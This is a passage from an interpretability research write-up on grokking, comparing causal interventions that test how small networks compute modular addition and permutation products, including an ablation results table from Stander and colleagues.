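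If the same number of neurons is removed from two opposite quarters of the circle, the leftover is 1.9 times the wanted wave with either function, and the group favours candidates in the same small part of the circle whatever the inputs are. Finding this pattern in a trained network would be strong evidence for the integral, since it is hard to see why any other account would predict it. He and colleagues varied the spread of phases only in networks whose weights they had constructed themselves.

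### Experiments on either side of the step

Several recent studies intervene on networks of this kind, but either before or after the multiplication. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained transformers of the same size as the 2023 network to do arithmetic in two "languages", meaning separate sets of symbols for the same 113 numbers. They kept only the average activation and the five strongest waves, using waves in a + b for addition and a − b for subtraction. Mean accuracy stayed between 94.1% and 100% across tasks and training conditions. When they removed the five waves and kept everything else, accuracy fell by 98.7 to 99.6 percentage points.

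This is good evidence that the logits depend on those waves, and it covers many more networks than the 2023 analysis, with 20 for each of five training conditions. But Riemenschneider and Frank took the waves from finished activations, where all three models predict the waves will be present.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests the input side by keeping only the strongest frequencies in the neurons' input weights and counting how many are needed for 95% of the original test accuracy. With P = 31, networks trained by backpropagation with the Adam optimizer need 6.7 on average, and those trained with an alternative learning rule, DFC, need 9.3. This measures how many waves the neurons rely on, another point on which the three models agree.

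*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) comes close to running this test. It uses distributed alignment search, trained on 1,000 pairs of runs, to find directions that act as one of the two inputs in a comparison task. For modular addition, it only measures which frequencies are present in the residual stream, because earlier work had already identified the Fourier waves, which seems to have made a causal test look unnecessary.

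### A precedent from permutations

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested a proposed mechanism much more thoroughly. Their networks have one layer of ReLU neurons, take two reorderings of five objects, and should output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had proposed that such networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices, a mechanism close to the product model for modular addition.

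Stander and colleagues concluded instead that each neuron detects whether the result has a certain property, such as a particular object ending up in a particular place. When it does, the two inputs' contributions to the pre-activation cancel. If so, it should matter whether the pre-activation is zero, but not whether it is positive or negative. They tested this prediction in 128 trained networks.

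| Change to the network | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97·10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' contributions | 100% | 1.97·10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of the left input's contribution only | 0% | 22.39 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69·10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 | 88% | 0.029 |

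The predictions were correct, and the absolute value even lowered the loss by a factor of about five million. Stander and colleagues say they would not expect this drop if the neurons multiplied matrices, and that they found no sign of such multiplication except in one trivial case, where the matrices are single numbers.

But they designed these interventions to test their own mechanism, and the results don't clearly rule out matrix multiplication. Reversing the sign of both factors leaves a product unchanged, and reversing one sign turns the best answer into the worst, so both readings predict the effects of the sign changes. The earlier proposal doesn't predict the improvement with the absolute value because it doesn't specify how ReLU neurons multiply. With the added assumption that the product comes from the even part of ReLU, it would predict that the network still works with |x|.

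Reversing a sign would be just as uninformative for modular addition, because it shifts the wave of *a* by half a circle and all three models then predict a peak on the opposite side. Doubling the wave is a better experiment because the product model and the half-angle model predict different answers.
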